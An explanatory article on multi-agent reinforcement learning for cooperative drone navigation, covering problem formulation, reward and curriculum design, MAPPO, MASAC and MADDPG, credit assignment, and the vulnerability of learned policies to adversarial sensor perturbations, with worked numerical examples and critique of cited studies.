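# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperative drone navigation, and the vulnerabilities it introduces

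## What cooperative drone navigation is and how learning enters it

Cooperative drone navigation is the task of flying several uncrewed aircraft to their destinations at the same time, through shared space, without hitting obstacles or each other. Each drone can sense what is near it but has little or no information about anything farther away. *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Su and Aouf, 2026) lists disaster response, industrial inspection and warehouse automation as typical uses, in cluttered places with blocked views and no global positioning.

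Multi-agent reinforcement learning is one way of producing the control software for such a team. Nobody writes the avoidance manoeuvres by hand. A simulated team flies one trial after another, a scoring rule rates each moment of the flight, and an algorithm adjusts the drones' neural networks so that well-scored behaviour becomes more frequent. (Researchers in the field call each drone an agent.)

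### Planned routes, written rules and learned behaviour

Conventional route planning uses algorithms such as A* and Dijkstra's to search a map for a short path around the obstacles, which the drone then follows. Su and Aouf object that this requires complete knowledge of the surroundings in advance and cannot coordinate several aircraft in real time. Their objection is plausible for a collapsed building, but much less so for a warehouse whose owner has the floor plan. They also did not test the objection, because their experiments compare their method only with other learning methods and not with a planner.

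Hand-written avoidance rules can work without a full map. One family uses the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all velocities that would make a drone collide with a neighbour that holds its present course. Choosing a velocity outside the set avoids a collision as long as the neighbour does hold its course, but a teammate running the same rule will not. Another family, the artificial potential field, treats obstacles as hills and the goal as a valley, and the drone moves downhill. Huang, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *A Learning Framework For Cooperative Collision Avoidance of UAV Swarms*, argue that velocity obstacles cause frequent changes of speed and direction, which drain the battery, and that potential fields contain hollows where the slope vanishes and a drone gets stuck or oscillates. In both families, each drone treats its teammates as moving obstacles, so there is little cooperation.

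A planner can also search for a good manoeuvre during the flight, by generating many candidates, scoring them and improving the best. The paths are better but the search takes time. Huang and colleagues measured a learned policy against their own earlier planner of this kind, in a two-dimensional simulation where the drones keep a constant speed and only steer:

| Measure | Search-based planner | Learned policy |
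|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.48 s | 0.006 s |
| Energy cost, estimated from the curvature of the path | 134.88 | 19.72 |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 38.70 | 24.78 |
| Smallest distance to a teammate | 40.31 | 29.45 |

The gain in speed matters because a drone flying at 10 m/s covers almost five metres in 0.48 seconds but only six centimetres in 0.006 seconds. Huang and colleagues achieve it by running the heuristic search only during training, where it helps to construct the score, so the drone doesn't have to do this slow computation in flight.

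The simulation counts any approach closer than 20 units as a collision, so the spare margin to obstacles shrank from 18.70 to 4.78 units. Huang and colleagues write that safety is "still guaranteed" because the minimum distance stayed above 20, but that result covers only the flights they ran and doesn't guarantee that later flights will be safe. The energy figure also deserves some caution because its reported spread (31.8) is larger than its average.

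So the case for learning is that drones must navigate unknown surroundings with partial views, among many aircraft reacting to one another, and faster than a slow search allows. Demonstrated safety is not part of that case. In a maze not used in training, Su and Aouf's two simulated drones both reached their goals in 15 of 20 flights, and 2 of the 20 involved a collision. In a training maze with obstacles laid out to trap the drones, 8 of 20 flights involved a collision.

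### One time step of one drone

Reinforcement learning divides a flight into short time steps. At each step, the drone receives an observation. In Su and Aouf's simulation, this is a list of 33 numbers, including the direction and distance to the goal, the drone's velocity and the distance to the nearest obstacle in each of eight sectors around it. The drone then takes an action, here three numbers that command its forward, sideways and vertical velocity. The simulator moves the drone and returns a reward, a single number that is higher for progress and lower for, say, a near miss.

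The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into the next action. One observation is often too little to act on. For example, a single range reading gives the distance to a moving obstacle, but the drone needs at least two to tell whether the obstacle is approaching. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history of observations. Su and Aouf's policies use a history of 16 steps.

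Training does not aim at the reward of the present step alone, since a drone that never detours would never get round a wall. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk according to its delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the current reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Su and Aouf set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, and one 50 steps away by about 0.61.

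Discounting future rewards can lead training to favour a riskier route. Suppose the only reward is 1 for arriving, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. A safe route that takes 100 steps is worth 0.37. A shortcut that takes 50 steps but ends in a crash 30% of the time is worth 0.7 × 0.61, or about 0.42, so training will favour it. In this example, training will favour the safe route only if crashing carries a penalty at least about a third as large as the reward for arriving.

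A value function gives the expected return from a given situation if the drone keeps following its current policy. Another version gives the expected return if the drone first takes a particular action. Nobody knows these values in advance, so many training methods include a critic, a network that learns to estimate them and is used only in training, not to fly the drone. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current situation at 40. The drone acts, receives a reward of −1, and reaches a situation that the critic values at 45. The step has turned out better than expected by −1 + 0.99 × 45 − 40 = 3.55, so the algorithm makes that action somewhat more likely next time.

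### From one drone to a team

For several drones with a common goal, the standard mathematical model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each agent chooses its own actions, "partially observable" that none of them sees the whole situation, and "Markov" that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it. Amato defines it as a tuple of nine items, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

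| Symbol | Meaning | For two drones in a maze |
|---|---|---|
| I | The set of agents | Drone 1 and drone 2 |
| S | The possible states, each a complete and true description of the situation, with the odds of starting in each | Positions and velocities of both drones and of every obstacle |
| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | Velocity commands |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and everyone's actions | Flight physics and moving obstacles |
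| R | The reward for a state and the actions taken in it, one number for the whole team | Higher for arrivals, lower for collisions |
| Oᵢ | The observations that agent i can receive | Range readings, own velocity, direction to the goal |
| O | The probability of each set of observations, given the actions and the state they led to | What the sensors return, noise included |
| H | The horizon, or number of steps until the end | The time limit of the flight |
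| γ | The discount factor | 0.99 |

Most work uses either the horizon or the discount, rarely both, to keep the sum finite. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one policy per drone, each using only that drone's own history. Much of the later trouble arises because the aircraft moves according to the true state in S, but the policy acts on sensor observations in O.

Finding the best joint policy by brute force is infeasible even in toy problems. If a drone has two actions, left and right, and a sensor with two readings, clear and blocked, a three-step flight allows 7 different histories of readings, hence 2⁷ = 128 policies for one drone and 128² = 16,384 for a pair. At five steps, the pair has 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion. Learning methods therefore sample flights and improve the policies gradually, but Amato knows of none that is guaranteed to reach the best joint policy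 when the agents have only partial views. Controlling all the drones from one central computer with perfect radio links would remove the partial views, but with ten drones and ten possible headings each, the computer would still have to choose among ten billion joint actions at every step.

A drone learning alongside teammates must adapt to their changing policies, a difficulty that a lone drone does not face. For example, two drones might repeatedly meet head-on in a corridor. If both swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and score 1. Otherwise they collide and score −1. While drone B swerves right in eight encounters out of ten, drone A does best to swerve right too, for an average of 0.6. But B is also learning, and once it swerves right only three times in ten, the same choice earns A an average of −0.4. What A learned about the corridor is now wrong, although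 the corridor has not changed. Researchers call such a problem nonstationary. Amato notes that it can keep independent learners from ever settling, and that settling may still not be enough, because when "both right" and "both left" are equally good, two drones with accurate but separate value estimates have no way to agree on one. The usual remedy is to give the learning process access to every drone's information during training and remove that access in flight.

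Two further arrangements help the drones work as a team. The first is the team reward, a training score that depends on what the whole team achieves. In its pure form, every agent receives the same reward at every step, and *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) includes this in its definition of a Dec-POMDP. Sharing the reward discourages a drone from rushing to its goal at a teammate's expense, but it doesn't show which drone caused a result. If drone 2 clips a wall, drone 1 receives the same penalty even if it flew flawlessly. Su and Aouf combine a team term with a term for each drone's own progress. Huang and colleagues replace the common reward with a separate one for each drone, and get cooperation by computing all the rewards from one common map of the obstacles.

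In the other arrangement, called a shared policy or parameter sharing, every drone uses a copy of the same network weights. Experience from each drone improves the network that all of them use. The drones can still behave differently because they observe different things, and a designer can add an identifying number to each drone's input to let them specialise. Amato describes the practice as common, simple to implement and often effective.

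### When a small input change alters the action

This puts a neural network between the sensors and the controls, and the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples is well documented. An adversarial example is a genuine input altered slightly, in a way chosen to make the network give a wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda picture that looks the same to a human after the alteration, but that the network no longer classifies as a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with an alteration about as large as the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

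Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect as many small changes adding up. For example, suppose a unit multiplies each of 200 sensor readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.5 or −0.5 and adds up the results. The drone turns left if the total is above zero and right if it is below. The true readings give −0.6, so the drone should turn right. Shifting every reading by 0.01, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, adds 0.005 per reading, or 1.0 in all. The total becomes +0.4 and the drone turns left. On a sensor with a range of 12 metres, a shift of 0.01 is 12 centimetres. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.07, so a test with ordinary sensor noise can miss the problem.

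The total shift depends on the number of inputs. With eight range readings instead of 200, the same shifts add only 0.04 and the drone still turns right. A drone with few sensors is not necessarily safe, though, because deep networks are not single adding units. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports tests that contradict the additive account for deep networks. The networks' response was markedly non-linear even close to the original input, and unusually so in the directions that lead to adversarial examples. The toy sum shows that small changes can add up, but measuring how much they affect a particular policy requires testing that policy.

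A wrong turn by one drone changes what its neighbours observe a moment later. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this makes learned teamwork brittle, because a partial failure of coordination puts the remaining agents in situations that were rare in training. A shared policy makes the team more vulnerable because every drone carries the same weights, so an input that misleads one drone will mislead any other that receives it.

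## Setting up the task: what each drone senses, may do and is rewarded for

Before training a team of drones, the designer must choose what each policy observes, which commands it can give and what reward it is trained to increase. Su and Aouf describe these choices for two simulated drones flying through a series of walled mazes. Most parts of their design address a specific way that training goes wrong, so the design also serves as a guide to common failures.

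### What each drone observes and commands

The 33 numbers in each observation fall into seven groups:

| Numbers | Content | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Displacement to the goal | Position |
| 3 | Own velocity | Motion |
| 8 | Distance to the nearest obstacle in each 45-degree sector | Laser scanner |
| 8 | Change in those distances since the last scan | Laser scanner |
| 3 | Previous action | Memory |
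| 4 | Signs of recent hovering or circling | Record of visited cells |
| 4 | Shape of the surroundings | Laser scanner |

Twenty of the 33 numbers in the policy's input depend on the laser scanner, so a single scanner fault could corrupt most of the input. The goal displacement and the record of visited cells both depend on the drone's position, which a real drone would have to estimate in a building without satellite positioning. An error in that estimate would shift both the displacement and the record.

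The scanner returns about 500 points per turn, and the drone keeps only the nearest in each sector. This makes the input small but discards detail. Suppose a drone faces a wall 3 m away. The forward sector covers about 2.5 m of that wall, and a 1 m doorway in the middle would raise the reading by only 4 cm, so the observation would be almost the same as for a solid wall.

The four shape numbers measure how far the surroundings resemble a dead end, a wall on one side, a narrow entrance and an open area. A fixed formula computes them from the sectors that obstacles block. For example, the dead-end score is

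(blocked sectors − 5)/3 × (1 − (g − 1)/2)

where g is the longest run of clear neighbouring sectors, and the formula limits each factor to the range from 0 to 1. With seven sectors blocked and one clear, the score is 2/3 × 1, or about 0.67. These numbers also control a mixture of experts, which means that the policy has four alternative output heads and a small network blends their proposals according to the shape of the place. The aim is for the drone to learn how to leave a dead end in general, and not how to leave one particular corner of one maze.

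None of the 33 numbers identifies the teammate, and the drones don't communicate. A teammate appears only as a short scanner reading, just as a wall does, and one flying higher or lower may not appear at all because the scanner sweeps a single horizontal plane. Other designs give drones more information about their teammates. *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance* (Hickling, Wynne and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, gives each of two drones the distance to the other and a section of a map that both build. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives each drone the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours by radio. These inputs should make coordination easier, but the added map or radio link can carry errors from one drone to another.

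In the maze design, the policy outputs a velocity command and a conventional flight controller keeps the drone level, so a bad command sends the drone in the wrong direction. Chiu and colleagues let the policy set the thrust of each rotor directly, which means a bad output can tip the drone over.

### The reward for each drone's own flight

Su and Aouf reward a drone for arriving and penalize it for crashing, and they add smaller rewards and penalties at every step. An untrained drone hardly ever arrives, so it would learn very little from the arrival reward and crash penalty alone.

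The main one concerns distance. A drone gains reward when it gets closer to its goal than it has been before, and loses reward when it is farther away than its closest distance so far. Suppose the goal is 5 m away behind a wall, and the only way round takes the drone out to 9 m from the goal. The drone is penalised at each step of the detour, so training may favour staying against the wall. To counter this, the formula reduces the distance penalty when the goal is hidden and the scanner indicates a corridor.

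Other reward terms discourage wandering. The drone earns a full novelty bonus for a cell it has never visited and half the bonus for one it has visited three times. It loses points for circling repeatedly and for flying within either of two warning distances of an obstacle.

Behaviour depends heavily on the relative sizes of these terms, and the paper does not include any of the weights. A collision penalty that is too small encourages risky shortcuts, but one that is too large can stop the drone from moving. Suppose that early in training a moving drone arrives in 5% of flights, for a reward of 10, and crashes in 60%, for a penalty of 5. Moving then gives an average reward of 0.5 − 3.0 = −2.5, while hovering gives 0.

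Agents do sometimes learn to stay still. In *IMAGINE* (2026), a simulated indoor exploration task, they did so to avoid possible collisions. *Sensor to Pixels* (2026) varied the penalty for losing a neighbour in a swarm that had to gather. At −1, every agent stayed where it was. At 0, the swarm gathered quickly, but success dropped significantly with 20 agents, so the chosen value was −0.5. Leaving out a reward can also keep agents from moving. When *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) removed the reward for staying with the group, the followers hovered at their starting positions while the leader flew off. A team that stays still has very few collisions, so a designer has to look at arrivals and collisions together.

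### The reward for the team

Su and Aouf add a team reward to the sum of both drones' individual rewards:

team reward = c₁s − c₂δ − c₃(ΔT/T) + b

Here s is the progress of the least advanced drone, from 0 to 1. δ is the "inter-agent distance gap", which the paper doesn't define further but which most naturally means the difference in how far the drones have got. ΔT is the number of steps between the two arrivals, and T is the length of the flight. The last term, b, contains a penalty for a team collision and one-off bonuses for when all the drones have made good progress, come near their goals or arrived. The c's are weights.

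Consider two drones at progress 0.9 and 0.4. The synchronisation term follows the minimum, so s is 0.4. The table sets c₁ and c₂ to 1 for illustration and measures the gap in units of progress:

| Situation | s | Gap | s − gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 at 0.9, drone 2 at 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Drone 1 advances to 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Drone 2 advances to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The leader gains nothing from s by moving further ahead, and on this reading of δ the gap term penalizes it for doing so. The leader's individual reward still increases with progress, so the net incentive depends on the unpublished weights.

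Such a reward might teach a team to wait for a stalled member. If drone 2 stops for good at 0.4, s stays at 0.4 and the team cannot earn the all-arrive bonus, whatever drone 1 does. This inference is easy to test in simulation by stopping one drone halfway and recording whether the other still arrives, and how much later than usual.

The effect may not be strong in this design. The drones observe too little of each other to wait deliberately, and in one weakened version of the system, drone 1 reached its goal in 14 of 20 flights while the whole team succeeded in only 5, so drone 1 finished without its partner in at least nine flights. The risk would be greater in a design that tells each drone how far its teammates have got.

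It is also unclear how much the team reward contributes. The paper defines the arrival gap as one of its four measures but never reports it, and none of its experiments removes the team reward.

### Copying the team's own rare successes

Team success is much rarer than individual success at the start of training. If each of two drones arrives in one flight out of ten, independently of the other, both arrive in one out of a hundred. That would be about 15 flights in a training run of 1,500, the length Su and Aouf used when comparing methods. In the training record, the team success rate stays near zero for hundreds of flights.

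The remedy is to store successful flights and train the drones to imitate them, with no human pilot involved. A cooperative buffer stores flights in which both drones arrived within 100 steps of each other. A smaller buffer for each drone stores flights in which only that drone arrived. Quotas for each maze and each pair of start and goal positions prevent easy routes from crowding out hard ones.

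The networks then learn from these flights by behaviour cloning, which penalises the squared difference between the action the policy proposes and the recorded one. The weight of this penalty rises from 0.03 to 0.40 as the cooperative buffer fills, and flights with one arrival count a third as much as flights with two. Without the buffers and the cloning, success on the fifth maze stayed near zero for the first 800 training flights, apart from brief rises.

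Su and Aouf also present the buffers as a remedy for unequal learning. Each of their drones has its own network, so one can improve while the other does not. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a form of this called the lazy-agent problem, in which one agent learns something useful and training then discourages the other from exploring, because its experiments would worsen the first agent's results. A designer can spot this problem when one drone regularly arrives but the team does not succeed.

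The individual buffers probably don't help the slower drone much. Each buffer contains only its own drone's arrivals, so a drone that never arrives has nothing to copy. The minimum-progress term is a more direct remedy, because only the slower drone can raise it. Training also swaps the drones' start and goal positions, so both practice the same routes.

### Taking over when a drone gets stuck

Even with these rewards, a drone can settle into a local trap, such as a dead end that points towards its goal. Su and Aouf add a rule-based module that watches the recent flight path for four patterns:

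- hovering in one place;
- passing repeatedly through the same cells;
- making no progress close to the goal, with an obstacle nearby;
- making no progress far from the goal, while covering a lot of ground.

When one of these occurs and the drone is not close to its goal, the module overrides the policy for a while and steers the drone itself. It scores each possible direction by how new and clear it is, and subtracts points for turning back. If most directions are blocked, it prioritizes the clearest one.

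Of the three parts that the experiments removed one at a time on the fifth maze, this one mattered most:

| Version | Team success during training |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 30–45% early on, about 80% at the end |
| Without the override | Near zero for 800 flights, about 40% at the end |
| Without the buffers and cloning | Near zero for 800 flights, unstable |
| With one output head in place of four | About 70% at the end, reached more slowly |

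Without the override, the collision rate rose to about 90% within the first 100 flights and then settled at 70–80%, because the drones kept hitting the walls of dead ends.

The override makes it harder to tell what the network has learned. The training procedure stores the actions that the drones executed, so cloning also copies the module's manoeuvres into the policy, and Su and Aouf expect the policy to need the module less and less. But they don't report how often the module took control during the final tests, so those results describe the network and the module together. Hickling and colleagues separate the learned policy from outside help more cleanly. Early in training, their drones fly a weighted average of the policy's action and a conventional planner's, and the planner's share gradually falls from 100% to zero.

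### Deciding when the team may move on

A curriculum presents easy tasks first and harder ones later. *IMAGINE* compared this with training on all difficulty levels at once, which failed to produce stable learning because the policies could not meet the levels' conflicting demands. A curriculum also needs a rule for when to move to the next level. If that rule considers only success, a team can advance by reaching its goals through reckless flying.

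Su and Aouf therefore require the team to reach a minimum success rate and stay within a maximum collision rate to pass each maze. After a pass, the team flies all the earlier mazes again, and any maze it now fails goes back into training. To guard against forgetting, 40% of ordinary training flights also take place in mazes the team has already passed. *AC-MASAC* (2026) uses a similar test for a swarm that follows a leader, but also requires the swarm to earn steady rewards and keep formation.

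The protection depends on how strict the limits are. To pass the fourth maze, a team had to succeed in at least 75% of flights and have collisions in at most 40%. The trained team scored 80% and 40%, so it passed despite a collision in two flights out of five. Of its 20 flights, 16 succeeded and 8 had a collision, so at least four counted as successful even though a drone had hit something.

Another weakness is that a team tested repeatedly is more likely to pass by luck. Su and Aouf test the team every 100 training flights. If each test consists of 20 flights and the pass mark is 75%, a team whose true success rate is 65% has about a 25% chance of passing any one test, and about a 75% chance of passing at least one of five. *IMAGINE* instead required agents to pass repeatedly. Agents that had to cover 80% of the area 20 times before moving on did better than those that had to do so 15 times,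 and requiring it only once worked less well than requiring it 10 or 15 times.

### How well the trained team flew

The final tests consisted of 20 flights in each maze:

| Maze | Flights in which both drones arrived | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (basic) | 19 | 1 |
| 2 (basic) | 20 | 0 |
| 3 (basic) | 18 | 3 |
| 4 (traps) | 16 | 8 |
| 5 (traps) | 16 | 1 |
| 6 (traps) | 20 | 0 |
| 7 (moving obstacles) | 16 | 4 |
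| Unseen maze | 15 | 2 |

A drone could count as having "arrived" without reaching its exact goal. In the two mazes where every flight succeeded, the drones finished about 1.5 m from their goals on average, in a space 20 m by 20 m.

Su and Aouf compared the system with two standard training algorithms, which they call MAPPO and MASAC. On the fifth maze, the complete system succeeded in 16 of 20 flights, MAPPO in 11 and MASAC in 10. On the unseen maze, the figures were 15, 6 and 9. The advantage on the unseen maze is substantial, but 20 flights give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For example, 16 successes are compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The comparison with MAPPO is also uneven, because MAPPO received 21 numbers per observation instead of 33. Su and Aouf attribute this difference to the four shape numbers, which account for only a third of it.

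The unseen maze provides the best evidence for the mixture of experts. With one output head instead of four, the team succeeded on 5 flights rather than 15. The policy still received the shape numbers, so that information alone was not enough. However, four heads also give the network more capacity, and the experiment doesn't separate that from the effect of choosing among them. The maze was also unseen only in a limited sense, since the method relies on new mazes being made of familiar parts such as corridors and dead ends. All of these results come from simulation with two drones.

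### Rewards for larger teams

Su and Aouf expect their team reward to extend to any number of drones, with the variation in arrival times replacing the gap between two arrivals, but they have not tested this. One reason to doubt it is that, in a team of 24, the synchronisation term would rise only when the drone in last place moved forward, so the other 23 would get no credit from this term for their progress.

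Chiu and colleagues use a simpler reward, with no term for arriving together. It scores each drone on following its planned path, keeping clear of obstacles and neighbours, and saving effort, then adds up the team's scores. Later in training, a safety filter calculates the smallest correction that would keep the drone safe, and the reward penalises the policy for differing from the corrected action. While this penalty is active, saving effort counts for less. In a simulated task where eight drones swapped sides, removing this safety component reduced whole-team success from 48% to 14%.

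Their tests also show how quickly whole-team success becomes rare. They count a drone as successful only if it comes within 10 cm of its goal without a collision. In simulated flights along an obstacle-filled corridor, the results were:

| Team size | Drones that succeeded | Flights in which every drone succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.5% | 88% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 16% |

If the drones failed independently, a success rate of 88.2% each would mean that all 24 succeeded in only about 5% of flights (0.882²⁴). The measured 16% is higher, probably because one collision often involves two drones, so the failures fall in fewer flights. An all-arrive bonus under this definition would reward about one flight in six after training, and far fewer at the beginning. A summed reward avoids this problem, but a flight with 23 arrivals and one crash can still score well. Chiu and colleagues credit the summed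 reward for some of their advantage over conventional planners, but their experiments don't include a version trained without it.

*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) did make such a comparison, for drones that divide inspection tasks among themselves on a grid. Rewarding each drone for its own actions, with a collective reward when all the tasks were done, worked better in larger areas and with larger teams than giving every drone the same reward, and the drones needed fewer steps. But the simulation assumes that drones avoid collisions automatically, so it doesn't test whether individual rewards would make collisions more likely.

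A difference reward lies between these options. It gives each drone the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that drone. If three drones search ten rooms, and two of them would have searched seven without the third, the third receives 3. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that drones learned faster and performed better with this reward than with the plain team score. The advantage was clearest with four drones, where the other drones' actions most obscured each drone's contribution.

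## Choosing how the team learns and what its members share

After settling the observations, commands and rewards, the designer must choose a training method. The methods differ mainly in how much the drones share, from nothing to messages exchanged in flight. A designer can also combine them. Hickling and colleagues, for example, train one shared policy using central critics.

### Independent learners

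In independent learning, each drone runs an ordinary single-drone algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the surroundings. One version is independent Q-learning. Drone i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(o, a) of the return it can expect after observation o and action a, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Qᵢ(o, a) ← Qᵢ(o, a) + η [r + γ max Qᵢ(o′, a′) − Qᵢ(o, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, r the reward, γ the discount factor and o′ the next observation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, if the estimate is 4, the reward is 1 and the best next estimate is 6, the new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (1 + 5.94 − 4), or about 4.29. In flight, the drone takes the action with the highest estimate.

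Each drone needs only its own observations and rewards to train. The weakness is the nonstationarity described earlier. Q-learning makes this worse when it reuses stored steps, because old steps record teammate behaviour that has since changed.

Nguyen, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Swarm Trajectory Planning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, tested independent Q-learning on four simulated drones that had to reach their destinations while sharing the capacity of four mobile-phone base stations. Only 25.6% of the drones arrived in time, compared with 22.4% of drones that moved at random. The success rate rose briefly early in training and then fell again.

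Independent learning doesn't always fail this badly. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in small steps, has an independent version called IPPO. In *Two-Layer Reinforcement Learning-Assisted Joint Beamforming and Trajectory Optimization for Multi-UAV Downlink Communications* (2026), IPPO outperformed the central-critic version for the first 50,000 training steps, although its results later oscillated. That makes it a simple baseline. However, not every method labelled IPPO is fully independent. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025) reports a 91% success rate for "IPPO" but lists the method as having a centralised critic.

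### One shared policy

With a shared policy, the experience of every drone adjusts the same weights θ:

θ ← θ + η Σᵢ Âᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ)

π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aᵢ after observation oᵢ, and ∇ log π is the change of weights that would make this action more likely. Âᵢ, the advantage, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. A positive advantage makes the action more likely next time, whichever drone took it.

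If four drones share one network and each flies 100 steps, the network gets 400 training examples, whereas separate networks would get 100 each. The examples overlap somewhat because the drones fly in the same place at the same time. The drones need no radio link in flight, but their sensors must produce the same kind of numbers in the same order, and their airframes must respond similarly to commands.

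Sharing a policy also makes it harder for drones to take different roles. Suppose two drones approach a narrow gap from opposite sides and receive identical observations. If the policy always gives the same output for the same input, either both enter or both wait. If each drone independently enters with probability p, exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%.

Drones that share a policy can still act differently when their inputs differ. In flights by Hickling and colleagues, one drone held its position while the other flew through a narrow passage, although both used the same policy and no one had programmed the order. However, the drones also ran separation checks outside the policy, so the flights don't show that the policy alone had learned to take turns.

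### A central critic for training

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses information from all the drones during training, but each drone then flies using its own observations. Sharing this information in training is practical because a simulator already holds every drone's position and actions. Three widely used algorithms, MADDPG, MAPPO and MASAC, train with a central critic.

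Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* that a critic with access to every agent's observations and actions makes the learning problem stationary. This is true of a single step, since the next state follows fixed rules once the current state and all the actions are known. But the return also depends on what the teammates do later, so the correct value still changes as their policies change.

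MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) dates from 2017 and suits continuous commands such as velocities. Each drone has its own policy and, as *Age of Information Optimization in Laser-charged UAV-assisted IoT Networks* (2025) describes, its own central critic. The policy outputs one definite command aᵢ, and training changes its weights θᵢ in the direction

average of (∂aᵢ/∂θᵢ) × (∂Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N)/∂aᵢ)

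where x contains all the drones' observations and N is the number of drones. The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as the drone's command changes. If the estimate rises by 3 for each extra metre per second, training makes the drone faster. The danger is that the slope may be wrong. If the critic has little data on fast flight and overrates it, training pushes the policy straight towards that error.

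MASAC (multi-agent soft actor-critic) guards against this by training two critics and using the lower estimate. It also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, so that the drones continue to explore. The critics learn to predict the target

y = r + γ(1 − d)[min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where d is 1 if the flight has ended and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, and α sets the value of randomness. Suppose the reward is 1, the critics estimate 20 and 24, α is 0.2 and log π is −1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × (20 + 0.3), or about 21.1. Using the higher estimate would have given 25.1.

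MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) uses the critic to calculate advantages. In the version by Nguyen and colleagues, the critic V(x) receives the state of the whole team and estimates the return. At each step, the error δ is the reward plus the discounted next estimate, minus the present estimate. The advantage combines the errors from this step onward:

Â = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

A λ near 0 relies mostly on the critic's next estimate, and a λ near 1 relies more on the rewards that followed. The policy then maximises PPO's clipped objective:

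L = average of min[ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â]

ρ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability, and the clip limits ρ to a narrow range around 1. Take an action with an advantage of 2, an old probability of 0.20 and ε = 0.2. Raising the probability to 0.30 makes ρ 1.5, but the objective counts only 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. Going beyond 0.24 therefore brings no further gain, which discourages a drastic change after a few lucky flights.

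The clip applies to each drone's action separately, so the team's joint behaviour can still change quickly. If four drones each make their part of a manoeuvre 1.2 times as likely, the joint manoeuvre becomes 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, times as likely, and with eight drones the factor is about 4.3.

The main practical argument for the three algorithms is that none of them needs its critic in flight. The policy's own inputs must still contain enough information, however. A critic might receive the position of a teammate hidden behind a corner and correctly assign a low value to flying on, but the drone cannot react to a teammate it doesn't observe. At best, training makes it slow down at every blind corner. The policies of Nguyen and colleagues avoid communication between drones, but each drone's input includes the number of aircraft using every base station, which some part of the network has to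 supply during the flight.

Central critics also become harder to train as the team grows. Su and Aouf's critic takes 66 observation values as input for two drones, and the same design would take 792 for 24. Persson and colleagues trained teams of one to nine drones to relay a message between two base stations, and compared them with a hand-written planner. MAPPO matched the planner's score with up to five drones, fell slightly behind with seven and further behind with nine. MADDPG matched it with up to three and deteriorated badly with seven or more.

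The comparison between the algorithms is rough because MAPPO chose from a fixed list of moves, MADDPG used continuous ones, and their observations differed. The task had no obstacles or collisions, and every drone had perfect information, so navigation without these simplifications could be harder to scale.

### Dividing the credit for a team reward

A central critic can estimate the team's return accurately without showing which drone earned it. Working this out is the credit assignment problem.

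Suppose two drones are looking for an exit. Drone 1 can wait or advance into the corridor that contains the exit. The team scores 10 if drone 1 advances and 0 if it waits. Drone 2 is in a side room, where it can turn left or right, but neither turn affects the score. Drone 2 currently turns left 50% of the time, and drone 1 advances 40% of the time, so the average score is 4.

On one flight, drone 1 advances, drone 2 turns left and both receive a reward of 10. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of 4, each drone gets an advantage of 6. Training then correctly makes drone 1 more likely to advance, but it also makes drone 2 more likely to turn left. Right turns will receive the same undeserved credit on other flights, so the errors eventually cancel out. Until then they add noise to training, and the noise increases with the size of the team.

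COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a method from 2017, gives each drone a separate baseline. It holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages the critic's estimate over everything the drone itself might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, b))

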